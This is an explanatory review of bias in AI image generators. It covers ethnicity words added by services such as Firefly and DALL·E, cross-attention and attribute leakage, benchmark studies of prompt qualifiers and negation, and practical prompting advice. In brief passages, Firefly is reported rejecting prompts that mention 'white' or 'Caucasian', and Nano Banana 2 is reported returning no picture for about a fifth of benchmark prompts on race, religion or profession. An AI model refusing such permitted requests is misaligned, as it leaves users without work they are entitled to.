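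The letter is short and doesn't name the services or give the number of photos. Some of the 25 services may also run on the same underlying model, which would mean fewer than 25 separate tests. Still, if most such tools kept the hijab intact, it would be very surprising to try 25 and find none that did so reliably.

In October the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove a hijab from a photo when a user asked. Young (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* that both ChatGPT and Grok did. There may be good reasons for them to refuse, especially if the photo shows someone other than the user, but following the request isn't demographic substitution.

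Gemini came closer to substitution when it removed the hijab after the user asked it to make the woman look more western. Many women in western countries wear hijabs, so the request didn't necessarily require removing it. But the user may well have meant that, which makes this a weaker case than the headshots.

### Sign, custom or costume

Whether a picture contains religious dress often depends on who is wearing the garment and where. Many married Orthodox Jewish women cover their hair, and so do some Christian women in church. A headscarf alone therefore wouldn't have shown that the Israeli teacher was Muslim, but the Arabic on the blackboard made that much more likely. A turban may be a Sikh article of faith, everyday wear in parts of Rajasthan, a Hindu bridegroom's wedding dress, or part of a wizard's costume.

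*Now you see me, now you don't* (Alfano, Abedin and colleagues, 2024) examines 600 pictures from DALL-E mini, an open-source generator now called Craiyon. The researchers combined five adjectives with twelve nouns to make prompts such as "devout boy" and "religious people", and generated ten pictures for each. Three of them independently labelled the people in the pictures as Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or indistinct. They took robes as a sign that someone was Muslim if the person stood near what looked like a mosque, but not if the background was plain, because people of other religions and cultures wear similar robes.

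It's reasonable to count scenery as evidence of a person's religion, but the results then depend partly on how often a generator draws that scenery. If two generators drew the same robes equally often but one also tended to add mosques, that one would seem to draw many more Muslims. The results also depend on which categories are available. Alfano and colleagues had none for Sikhs or Jews, so their method couldn't have correctly labeled the turbaned men drawn by Meta's chatbot.

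The main question was whether the generator treated Christianity as the norm, and the results partly supported this. Counts of religious dress are bad at detecting such a norm because most Christians don't wear anything that identifies them, so a generator could draw only Christians and still have a count of zero.

Comparisons with real populations have a similar weakness. The 3.4% figure for Delhi counts all Sikhs, including women, children and men who don't wear turbans, but leaves out non-Sikhs who do. This hardly matters when a generator puts turbans on three or four men out of five, but if it put them on 6% of its Indian men, census data wouldn't be enough to tell whether that was too many.

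An auditor would do better to record the garment first, for example as "scarf covering hair and neck", and judge the wearer's religion separately. For an elf in a headscarf, the religion would usually be recorded as "can't tell", unless the prompt or revised prompt called the scarf a hijab.

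## Why photographic faces appear in drawn pictures

When an image generator adds an ethnicity that nobody asked for, it sometimes seems to add an unwanted style too. On March 29, 2023, shortly after Adobe launched a test version of Firefly, a user posted results for two prompts in *The injection of racial modifiers ruins some prompts*. One was "Soviet Style propaganda poster of a female cosmonaut, illustrated, illustration". The other was "a dwarf carrying a rusty axe, fantasy art, d&d style, tolkien, warhammer". The user thought Firefly was obviously adding races to prompts, as DALL-E did. The user accepted that this might make technical sense if a model would otherwise blend everyone into the same mixture, but wrote that here it "clearly goes too far".

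The user complained about race and didn't mention photographs. Tracy.H, an Adobe community manager, replied that Adobe's attempts to be inclusive seemed to be putting realistic faces into artistic images. The user then conceded that "the heads mesh together better" with Firefly's "Art" style switched on. It had been off for all the pictures in the thread.

A customer and an Adobe manager both saw something wrong with the heads, which is decent evidence that the clash was real but much weaker evidence about its cause. The manager hedged with "it seems" and promised to discuss it with the team, and the thread ends without a diagnosis. The customer also ran the cosmonaut prompt on a version of Stable Diffusion for comparison, but the two systems differ in many ways besides whether words are added to the prompt.

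### How one word could change mainly the face

If Firefly was adding words, this is probably how the faces came to look photographic:

1. The software adds an ethnicity to the prompt, such as "Black".
2. In the training data that word mostly accompanied photographs, so it makes whatever it describes look more like one.
3. The word has most of its effect on the face.
4. The spacesuit, the axe and the background still follow "illustration" or "fantasy art".

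Cross-attention makes this possible because the words of a prompt compete for each patch of the picture. In simplified form, a patch receives

$$\sum_k a_k v_k, \qquad \text{with } \sum_k a_k = 1$$

where $v_k$ is the information from word $k$ and $a_k$ is the weight that the patch gives it. The weights add up to 1, so if "Black" gets more weight in the patch turning into a face, "illustrated" and the other words get less. In a patch of sky, "illustrated" may face hardly any competition. The text encoder softens this contest, since it adjusts each word for its neighbours, and "Black" in a prompt for a poster should already have a little of the poster in it.

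It is plausible but not proven that Firefly was adding ethnicities to prompts in March 2023. At the launch, an Adobe vice president said that the company had deliberately designed Firefly to generate diverse people, according to Popular Science's *Adobe built its Firefly AI art generator to avoid bias*, which doesn't explain how. In PetaPixel's *Adobe Firefly is Way Behind* (2023), a review from two days before the thread, a prompt for a happy couple produced couples whose race varied from image to image, but both partners were always the same race, as they would be if the software had added one ethnicity to the whole prompt. "Wedding photo, outside, daytime", which doesn't mention a person, gave only white couples. However, "wedding of two men" does mention people, and its results were also overwhelmingly white.

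Words added to the prompt are the likelier explanation for Firefly's photographic faces, because the hand-washing notice of 2025 had "Light skinned" written on it. But Adobe could also have made Firefly more inclusive by training it on more photographs of underrepresented groups, which might have produced photographic faces without any added words.

### Do ethnicity words make a picture more photographic?

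Adobe trained Firefly on hundreds of millions of images from Adobe Stock, its library of pictures for sale, along with openly licensed and public-domain material. Contributors to such libraries write titles and keywords so that buyers can find their pictures. Adobe's *Tips for effective titles and keywords* recommends demographic terms such as "Black woman" and "Latinx teen". In its examples, a photo of two men hugging has the keywords "Black" and "White", while an illustration of a woman in a laboratory has no word for race. This difference fits the explanation, but it comes from only one photo and one illustration, and Adobe updated the page in August 2026.

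The release forms that models sign for stock photographs are a better reason to expect such a pattern. Adobe's *Model tagger FAQ* encourages contributors to record on the form the model's ethnicity as it was "at the time of the shoot". The stock agency Stocksy adds ethnicity keywords itself when a contributor attaches a release. Imaginary characters don't sign releases, so drawings may well carry fewer of these labels. But illustrators can also label a drawing "Black woman", and the material that Adobe considered for training Firefly in 2025–26 included illustrations and vector drawings.

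Words like "woman" and "astronaut" also appear in many photo captions, so the explanation works only if an ethnicity word is tied to photographs more strongly than the words already in the prompt. Adobe's guidance doesn't include a count that would show whether it is.

The association might also differ between ethnicities. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million people in a large public set of captioned images, similar to the data behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion. They then looked for topics that occurred unusually often with each group, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

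$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

This value is positive when group $i$ and topic $t$ occur together more often than chance would predict. Anime and comics were among the leading topics only for East Asian men and women. A model trained on such data might draw an "East Asian" dwarf in a more cartoonish style rather than a more photographic one. However, the topics came from AI-written descriptions of the people, so they don't show how often the original captions used the words "East Asian".

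Girrbach and colleagues also tested how far such associations carry over into models. How often particular words and people occurred together predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because there were too few examples of non-white people alongside the concepts they tested.

The nearest thing to a direct test is Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*. They put words for gender identities into ten prompt templates, ran them through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had six people annotate 984 of the images, including for how photorealistic they looked. Some of the words also imply an ethnicity:

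| Words in the prompt | Average photorealism |
|---|---|
| "Latinx" terms | 2.8 |
| Ordinary terms such as "man" and "woman" | 2.7 |
| "Two-spirit" terms, used by some Indigenous people | 2.2 |

The gap between "latinx" and the ordinary terms is tiny, and "two-spirit" made pictures less photographic. The people in the "two-spirit" pictures were often cartoonish or abstract and wore an approximation of traditional Indigenous American clothes. These results give little support to the idea that ethnicity words generally make pictures look like photos. But the study was about gender, so it didn't compare "Black", "white" and "Asian", and only one of its ten templates asked for an illustration. It therefore hardly tested how an ethnicity word affects a picture when the prompt asks for a drawn style.

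Words for people don't always produce a photograph by themselves, either. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), DALL-E nearly always produced colour photographs when prompted for a "portrait" of a person with some character trait. Stable Diffusion tended to produce painterly, abstract images until the researchers added "Kodak Portra 400", a photographic film, to the prompt. Ethnicity words could plausibly make images more photographic, but this remains untested for the words that matter here.

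### Does the added word stay on the face?

The evidence on which parts of a picture an ethnicity word changes is mixed. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, found that asking for a different ethnicity changed the picture only superficially, for example by altering the skin tone but not the cultural setting. This fits the explanation, but it is based on the researchers' interpretation of the pictures, not on measurements of each region.

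Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, did measure regions. They added up the cross-attention weights in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make a heat map for each word of the prompt. Adjectives acted far beyond the nouns they described, and when the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, found a similar problem with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Earlier methods of varying the man's race also altered the house. To avoid this, they had to train their own method with outlines of the human figures. (This is an example of attribute leakage, and *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found that demographic words also change how objects look in more recent models.)

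The explanation requires "Black" to have a strong effect on the face and a weak one on the rest of the poster. If the word made the whole poster equally photographic, there would be no mismatch. A stronger effect on the face is plausible because an ethnicity word mostly describes skin, hair and features. These findings don't rule it out, but none of these studies measured it.

There is better evidence that style words control the rest of the picture. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, combined 80 subjects, 50 artists and art movements, and four sentence templates into 16,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion XL. Using heat maps like those of Tang and colleagues, they measured how much the region for the subject overlapped with the region for the style, then compared this with the usual overlap between either of those words and the other words in the prompt:

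$$\Delta = \text{usual overlap} - \text{overlap of subject and style}$$

A high $\Delta$ means that subject and style act on separate parts of the picture. On average, the subject word acted on the object and the style word on the background and texture. The average $\Delta$ was 0.43 for "giraffe" but only 0.03 for "person", the lowest of all the subjects. Style words therefore seem to affect people about as much as other words do, which should make a photographic head on a painted body less likely. However, the heat maps show only where a word acts, not which word has more influence when two words affect the same patch in different ways.

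A word in a prompt can add things to a picture that aren't part of the word's meaning. For example, a request for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, an artist who mostly painted women, produced a carrot with a woman. A word for a person could plausibly add a photographic finish in the same way.

### A photo setting, or just a weak model?

Firefly had a menu for choosing between photos, graphics and art, so the setting might have caused the photographic face. The default was "Art" in a later TechRadar review of the test version, *Adobe Firefly delivers the AI wow-factor, but soon reaches its creative limits*. The default may have been different in March, because the user hadn't selected "Art" and PetaPixel's reviewer wrote of having "ditched" the "Photo" setting. A photo setting would explain why the pictures looked more realistic than the prompt asked for, but it should have affected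 the axe as much as the face.

Early Firefly was also bad at following style words. PetaPixel found that "Portrait of a woman, wet plate" missed the look of that nineteenth-century photographic process, while "Wet plate portrait of a woman" came much closer. The dwarf prompt also had its style words at the end. But the cosmonaut prompt began with "Soviet Style", so word order can't fully explain the problem.

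Adobe wanted users to set the style with menus instead of adding more words to the prompt. According to CineD's *Adobe Firefly (Beta) Review*, the menus only added words to the prompt or removed them, and they didn't always work. If so, "Art" may have helped just by adding another word for the drawn style to the prompt.

PetaPixel and CineD also found that Firefly struggled to make convincing photographs of people, so it would be odd if it produced a perfect photographic face inside a poster. The community manager's word, "realistic", may be more accurate than "photographic", because the faces could have had soft shading and detailed skin without looking like real photos. Several of these causes probably acted together.

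### A test that would tell the explanations apart

The test needs an open model because the tester has to know exactly which words the model receives. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a suitable method. Stable Diffusion produces the same picture every time from the same prompt, starting noise and noise-removal schedule, so a tester can keep the noise and schedule fixed, change one word of the prompt, and attribute any difference in the picture to that word.

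The tester could start with "a dwarf carrying a rusty axe, fantasy art" and make 200 pictures from different starting noise. Then, with the same 200 starting points, the tester would add "smiling", "Black" or "Caucasian" before "dwarf". Raters who don't know the prompts would judge cropped faces and cropped backgrounds separately for how photographic they look. The explanations predict different results:

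| Explanation | No added word | "Smiling" | "Black" or "Caucasian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity words carry a photographic look | Drawn face | Drawn face | More photographic face |
| Any extra word dilutes the style | Drawn face | More photographic face | More photographic face |
| The model follows style words poorly | Often a photographic face | Often a photographic face | Often a photographic face |
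| A photo setting is on | Whole picture more photographic | Whole picture more photographic | Whole picture more photographic |

Adding "dark-skinned" would be a useful further check. It describes much the same face as "Black" but is probably rarer in stock keywords, so it should have a weaker effect if captions are responsible. A positive result would show that captions can cause this in Stable Diffusion, but not that they did in Firefly in 2023.

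### Are the people in drawings different?

If a model links ethnicity and style, the link might also work the other way, so that asking for a drawing changes who appears. The audits provide little evidence on this because they mostly used prompts for photographs. All 136 prompts in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) were for "a front-facing photo", and every prompt in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* included "photorealistic". In *A Friendly Face*, when DALL-E returned a drawing, the researchers reran the prompt until they got a photograph.

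*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares models built for different styles and finds those built for photorealism relatively unbiased. But it scores bias in general, including the spread of objects in the pictures, and doesn't count people by race.

Comparing photographs with drawings is also hard because a style can change how viewers perceive someone's ethnicity. In *NPRportrait 1.0* (2020), 225 people judged portraits that 11 programs had rendered as paintings, sketches, engravings and other styles. They often misjudged ethnicity in a puppet-like style, whose shading darkened the faces, and in flat portraits imitating the artist Julian Opie. An audit might therefore find more dark-skinned people in drawings only because of the shading.

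### Do current models still do it?

Newer models are much better at following prompts, which should make the clash rarer. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), a test of six models on more than 30 styles, all six could produce a picture in an isometric anime style. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to check whether pictures matched their prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched in 99.56% of cases and Google's Nano Banana 2 in 98.20%, compared with 77.90% for the older SD3. (Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for about a fifth of the prompts, mostly ones about race, religion or profession.)

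Later complaints about Firefly also tend to be about who appears. abpositive, who was making historical illustrations in 2025, objected to the ethnicities but didn't mention photographic faces. One user not mentioning them is weak evidence, and neither benchmark compared the style of the face with the style of the rest of the picture. A picture of a dwarf with an axe could pass a general check for matching "fantasy art" even if the head looked photographic. It is therefore unclear whether current models still produce the clash.

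## Controlled tests of adding qualifiers to the prompt

Someone who asks Firefly for a plumber and gets an unexpected person can add a word such as "Caucasian" and try again, as Adobe advises. OpenAI's software also added words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts. But a user wants a particular trait to appear in a particular picture, while a company that adds words automatically wants more variety across millions of pictures, which it can get on average even if the added words ruin some of them.

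### When the user names the trait

Naming a trait in the prompt sometimes has no effect. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (2024), Shin, Ahn and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a monk and got 50 Asian men in 50 pictures. When they asked for a "monk who is black", all 50 monks were still Asian. Given the same prompt, DALL·E 3 drew 3 Black monks in 53 tries, and Firefly drew 26 in 52.

Images matched the prompt better when the qualifier came first. The researchers put the qualifier before or after the rest of the prompt for 16 subjects, and scored how far the results were from the prompt, with 0 as a perfect match. Moving the qualifier to the front lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.65 to 0.26, Firefly's from 0.56 to 0.36 and DALL·E 3's from 0.51 to 0.41. "Black monk" is therefore more likely to work than "monk who is black". For Stable Diffusion, the likely reason is that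 its CLIP encoder adjusts each word only for the words before it, so "monk" takes on some of the meaning of "Black" only if "Black" comes first.

DALL·E 3's results are the least reliable of the three. To get around a limit on requests, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT produce many of the pictures in grids of nine. The people in the grids were often hard to classify, and their ethnicity was clearer when the researchers requested one picture at a time. The researchers also did all the labelling themselves.

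Newer models still have trouble with requests that go against their defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* has three prompts for each of its 1,831 scenes. For example, one prompt asks for a person sprinting on a track, the second for a Black person sprinting, and the third for a white person sprinting. The first shows the model's default, the second matches a stereotype about athletes, and the third contradicts it. The researchers made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, and used an AI model to judge which trait each picture showed.

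Overall, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 48% for requests that contradicted it. The gap was widest in scenes where all three pictures from the open-ended prompt showed the stereotype, with success rates of 97% and 54%. In those scenes, 31% of the pictures that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it instead. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture of "a woman mover helping with relocation".

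These rates don't apply to ordinary prompts, because the researchers kept only scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. The scenes cover gender, religion, jobs and other traits as well as race. But the comparison between the two kinds of request is fair, and Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap. In both models, qualifiers worked least well when the prompt asked for something the model was unlikely to draw without them.

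Trying again may help. If each picture has a 54% chance of success, a batch of four will include at least one correct picture about 96% of the time. This assumes that the failures are independent, but the results for the movers suggest that for some prompts they aren't.

Describing the scene in more detail is much less effective at changing a trait than naming the trait. For *ContextBias* (2026), Kolli, Emami and colleagues used four open models to make 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a suitable place and activity, and others added unrelated ones. The camera angle and composition changed with the setting, but signs of gender or ethnicity, typical clothes and tools mostly stayed the same.

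Their score for persistence is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{share of pictures with the trait (\%)}}{1 + \text{largest difference between settings (points)}}$$

Three of the models scored 100 for female dancers, which means every dancer in every setting was a woman. FLUX.1 scored only 19.7, but that could still mean 98.5% women, varying by four points. Kolli and colleagues left out settings strongly tied to a particular culture, so their results don't show whether adding "in medieval Norway" to the prompt would change a fisherman's ethnicity.

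Qualifiers that seem unrelated to a trait can still change it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues made 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six open models, using "corporate", "beautiful", "aesthetic", "neutral" or no qualifier. FLUX.1-dev drew men in 67% of its "corporate" portraits of surgeons and 5% of its "beautiful" ones. The share of men among Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics ranged from 21% to 94%, depending on the qualifier. Qwen-Image's results hardly changed, and none of the six models drew a male nurse, whatever the qualifier. The study didn't count ethnicity, but its results suggest that someone who adds "beautiful" to improve a picture of an elf may also change the elf's gender.

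Naming one trait in a prompt can also reduce variety in the others. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with prompts such as "a botanist" and "an Asian botanist", and scored only the traits that the prompt left open. Those traits varied less when the prompt named another trait. For instance, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. A user who names only an ethnicity may therefore get a narrower range of ages or body types than one who names no trait.

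### When the service adds a sentence

Services can ask for variety without naming an ethnicity. In 2022 Hritik Bansal and colleagues tested adding sentences to prompts to say that anyone can hold a given role. One sentence adds the condition "if all individuals can be" a doctor, for example, whatever their skin colour or race. Their test set, ENTIGEN, had 246 prompts about gender, skin colour and culture, according to *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

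Adding diversity qualifiers to a prompt for a doctor does little harm, but the historical record limits who should appear in a picture of a real event. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how such qualifiers affect pictures of historical events. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, came out after the Gemini episode and has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs an event with a group of people who took part in it.

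The researchers had GPT-4o propose the events and groups. They then retrieved Wikipedia passages, which GPT-4o used to record which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct. For each case, the researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the faces of representative people from the group, and used FairFace to sort the faces into seven racial groups or two genders.

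They compared the pictures with the record in four ways:

- Main-group accuracy measures whether the most common race in the picture is the right one.
- Accuracy on the groups involved goes through all seven races and counts how often the picture is right about whether each was present.
- The F1 score uses the same information, but gives separate weight to the groups that should appear and those that shouldn't. A picture can't score well just by leaving out groups that were absent.
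- Excess diversity is the number of races in the picture minus the number in the record, as a percentage of seven. The ideal is 0.

The race results for DALL·E 3 show what Bansal and colleagues' sentence did, and how well three corrections worked:

| Added to the prompt | Main group | Groups involved | F1 | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.38% | 64.90% | 60.03% | 18.98% |
| Diversity sentence | 72.15% | 56.39% | 51.62% | 31.01% |
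| Sentence, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.14% | 62.92% | 58.51% | 23.51% |
| Sentence, with facts from a language model's memory | 77.14% | 60.89% | 56.48% | 26.28% |
| Sentence, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 81.06% | 69.46% | 63.30% | 14.40% |

An excess of 18.98% means the average picture had about 1.3 races too many. The added sentence raised that to 2.2, and the retrieved facts cut it to 1.0. DALL·E 3 therefore drew too many races even without the added sentence, perhaps because OpenAI's interface was already rewriting the prompts.

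The scores for the main group are worse than they look, because a picture that shows the wrong main group still scores 71%. It differs from the record on two of the seven races, the one that dominates the picture and the one that dominates the record, and matches it on the other five. A score of 72% is therefore hardly better than getting the main group wrong every time, although pictures with no single largest group complicate the comparison.

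A shorter phrase based on Bianchi and colleagues' work, "from diverse racial groups", reduced accuracy almost as much, so the problem isn't limited to one badly written sentence. With Bansal and colleagues' sentence, Stable Diffusion's accuracy on the groups involved fell less, from 63.70% to 60.79%. The gender results are less reliable because one row has the same four figures for both models, presumably by mistake.

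In the corrected versions, a language model worked on the prompt before DALL·E 3 drew the image. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but not reliably. The language model could conclude that only men had taken part in an event and still plan how to include women, because the prompt included a request for variety. Retrieved facts worked better because they gave DALL·E 3 a description of who had taken part.

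Wan and colleagues also gave DALL·E 3 facts that were close to the correct answers, because they retrieved them from Wikipedia with the same method they had used to label the cases. Their result is good evidence that DALL·E 3 can follow accurate information about who should appear, but weaker evidence that a service could find such information for an obscure event. Dwarves and elves have no historical record to retrieve, though a service could look up how a particular book describes them.

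### Rewriting each prompt separately

A service can have a language model rewrite each prompt instead of adding the same sentence to all of them. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) tested this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and prompts about jobs. With the original prompts, 25.4% of the people weren't white. The share was about 55% when ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral rewrote the prompts, and 47.5% when Llama did. The samples were small, with roughly 60 people in each.

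ChatGPT and Claude did well because they often described people by specific, visible traits, while Llama and Mistral were more likely to just add the word "diverse". All four had trouble predicting the image model's defaults. They didn't predict that it would draw mostly women for "an emotional person", so they varied the age and ethnicity but hardly varied the gender.

Peinl also tried five of the historical prompts that had embarrassed Google. He concluded that historically wrong pictures were possible but not very likely, though five prompts are too few to establish that. Rewriting caused a clearer problem with long, elaborate prompts, because it sometimes changed what the user had wanted. A service could reduce this problem by leaving detailed prompts alone.

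*IMPLICIT-Bench* also tested rewriting prompts, along with a method that adjusts the text encoder's output. When the researchers supplied the stereotype that a prompt was likely to trigger, the best versions improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points. The gain was at most 2.9 points when the system had to find the relevant stereotype in a database, so identifying the stereotype seems to be harder than correcting for it.

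Some recent open models have a language model built in as their text encoder. It follows a standing instruction, called a system prompt, on how to interpret what the user types. Park and colleagues, who studied "a botanist", found that these instructions can skew the result before any drawing starts. They tested several alternatives on plain job prompts, with a score that runs from 0 for an equal mix of people to 1 for the most uneven:

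| Instruction to the built-in language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Default, with the user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| The same fairness instruction every time | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| A new fairness instruction for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse. The version that worked had the language model first identify which stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then write an instruction to vary only the traits the user had not specified. Even so, 0.804 indicates a very uneven mix.

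Rewriting the user's prompt did little here, although it worked well for Peinl. The wording may explain the difference. One rewrite turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which describes the person no more specifically. There is no obvious way for an image model to show diversity in a picture of one doctor, but it can draw specific traits, as in "an elderly Black doctor".

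A service could also let the user choose the mix, as *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) proposes. The user picks a target, such as equal shares or the real makeup of a profession, and a language model looks up the figures and writes a separate prompt for each group. In the paper's example for doctors, the target is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". For 20 pictures, that would mean 11 white doctors, 4 Asian, 1 Black and 4 "Other", a label that is of little use as a description.

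Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts on four older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2, and found that skin tones moved towards the chosen target. They measured skin tone, not race, so the test doesn't show whether the pictures matched a racial target such as 19.7% Asian. The system also needs a set of pictures, because a single picture of a doctor can't be representative. However, the user can see what the software has added and why.

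### Why "no Asian people" fails

The Firefly customer in Canada who was getting mostly Asian people, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz, asked for no Asian people and then got only Asian people. The problem is that "no Asian people" puts the word "Asian" in the prompt, and the model has to use that word only to determine what to leave out. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, so a text encoder trained on them probably gets few examples of words used this way.

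Image models are bad at exclusions in general. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model setups on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The models produced a requested colour 85.0% of the time but avoided an excluded one only 31.3% of the time. A model that ignored "non-" would still avoid red about 15% of the time, so these models were closer to ignoring the prefix than to obeying it. Across all prompt types in the benchmark, 41.5% of the failures were pictures that showed exactly what the prompt had excluded.

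In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), Gautam, Bharati and colleagues had people look at pictures from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The unwanted thing was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures whose prompts excluded it. In a separate automatic test, a model would score 1 if things always appeared on request and never when excluded. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 scored only 0.093, though this was higher than the average of 0.027 for three open models on the same prompts.

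The volunteer who answered the Firefly customer blamed the exclusion itself, but these studies support the weaker claim that an exclusion usually has too little effect. It was very rare for something to appear only when the prompt excluded it (3 of the 600 pairs of pictures that people judged). A weak effect could be enough to explain the Firefly result. If the request changed nothing and nine in ten people were already coming out Asian, a picture of ten people would be entirely Asian about a third of the time.

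Neither study compared "a non-red cup" with plain "a cup", so they can't show whether mentioning the colour is worse than leaving it out. They also tested objects and scenes, not ethnicity. The same customer had a similar problem when a walrus turned up in a logo. After the customer wrote that animals weren't acceptable, every logo had one.

The text encoder is probably only part of the problem, because the image model also has to be able to use the distinction that the encoder makes. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes a way to remove the excluded idea from CLIP's embeddings, which improved accuracy by up to 37% on 107 prompts with an older type of generator. But when Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall score rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

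Many programs for running open models have a separate box for a negative prompt, which avoids the need to understand "no". The user types only the unwanted thing, and the program puts it in place of the blank prompt when it calculates how to change the picture:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{unwanted}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{unwanted}})$$

When $w$ is above 1, each step pushes the picture away from whatever is in the negative prompt box. Typing "Asian" there should work better than typing "no Asian people" in the main prompt, but it still doesn't specify who should appear instead.

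Describing what should appear in the image usually works better than saying what should not. In Gautam and colleagues' automatic test, FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and 0.027 when it used words like "no" and "not". An ethnicity has no opposite, so a user who wants to exclude one has to decide whom to ask for instead.

Firefly doesn't always allow that. The volunteer suggested prompts such as "Caucasian male carpenter", and the customer replied that Firefly treated "white" and "Caucasian" as violations of its terms. Firefly had also rejected a prompt from itsf999 that mentioned white skin. Two complaints don't show how often Firefly rejects such prompts, but for these users neither the exclusion nor the recommended alternative worked.

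### What to put in the prompt

The best-supported advice is to say what each person should look like, and to put the description before the noun. "A South Asian father, a South Asian mother and their South Asian daughter having breakfast" is a much better prompt than "A family having breakfast, no white people" because it doesn't depend on the model handling "no" correctly or applying one word to three people. It also leaves fewer details for a rewriting step to add. If age or build matters, the prompt should include that too, since naming one trait can make the others less varied.

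If the service rejects a word such as "Caucasian", it may still accept a physical description like "pale, freckled and red-haired". It might also accept a nationality, but that can add traditional clothes to the picture. When the default is strong, it makes sense to generate several pictures and change the wording if they all fail in the same way.

For a drawing, repeating the style next to the person is worthwhile, as in "a fantasy painting of a pale, red-bearded dwarf with a painted face, carrying a rusty axe". There is little evidence that this helps, but it takes almost no effort.

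An added word can also change the scenery and the other people, so once most of a picture is right, editing one region is safer than regenerating the whole image. The user selects the dwarf's face, for example, and describes only what should be there, including the style. This works best with a tool that leaves everything outside the selection unchanged. Some editors redraw the whole image even for a small change, so it is worth keeping the original for comparison.

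## Why an added word changes the rest of the picture

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 includes two pictures whose prompts differ by one word. The first prompt describes an elderly gentleman with tan skin and thinning gray hair, in mid-century clothes, reading a newspaper in a park. The second adds only that he is Japanese. The extra word changed the man's ethnicity, as it should, but OpenAI notes that it also transformed the blurred background.

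The card has a similar example in which a woman plays the violin in a dimly lit concert venue beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as "Asian", the violinist also looked Asian, although the prompt gave her no ethnicity. Describing him as "African" did not affect her.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the two park pictures started from the same random noise. If they didn't, the backgrounds would have differed somewhat even with identical prompts. The concert example is slightly stronger evidence because it has a row of pictures for each word.

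Firefly customers have run into the same problem without typing any such word, probably because of Adobe's location rule. In the thread that gino349578368ax4 started in March 2024, one customer asked for a wooden boat and got "an Asian wooden boat". The Swiss user whose comedians looked like cowherds also asked for a corporate setting and got the Alps in the windows. A third customer wrote that whenever the prompt included a person, all the buildings, scenery and clothes came out Asian. The person who started the thread asked for a full, enclosed theatre in the city and kept getting empty or open-air ones in the Andes or the countryside.

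### Binding failure or learned association?

Two faults could produce pictures like these. In a *binding failure*, the model doesn't apply a word to the right object, so "a red apple and a blue cup" produces a red cup. In a learned association, the model applies the word to the right object but has learned that other things go with it. Most photographs with "Japanese" in the caption were presumably taken in Japan, so a model trained on them learns to draw Japanese parks along with Japanese people.

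A tester can tell these apart by cutting the prompt down to the word and the one noun it describes. If "a Japanese man" by itself still produces Japanese scenery, the model associates that scenery with the word. If the change appears only when the prompt mentions a second person or object, binding failure is the more likely cause.

*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) comes close to running this test. Each prompt named a person, a country and an activity, as in "A woman from Bangladesh cooking". The prompts covered 16 countries and 10 activities and produced 960 pictures. In the published examples, Sudanese people wore flowing white robes and turbans whether they were cooking, buying groceries or taking a flight, while Australians wore clothes that suited the activity, such as tennis or golf.

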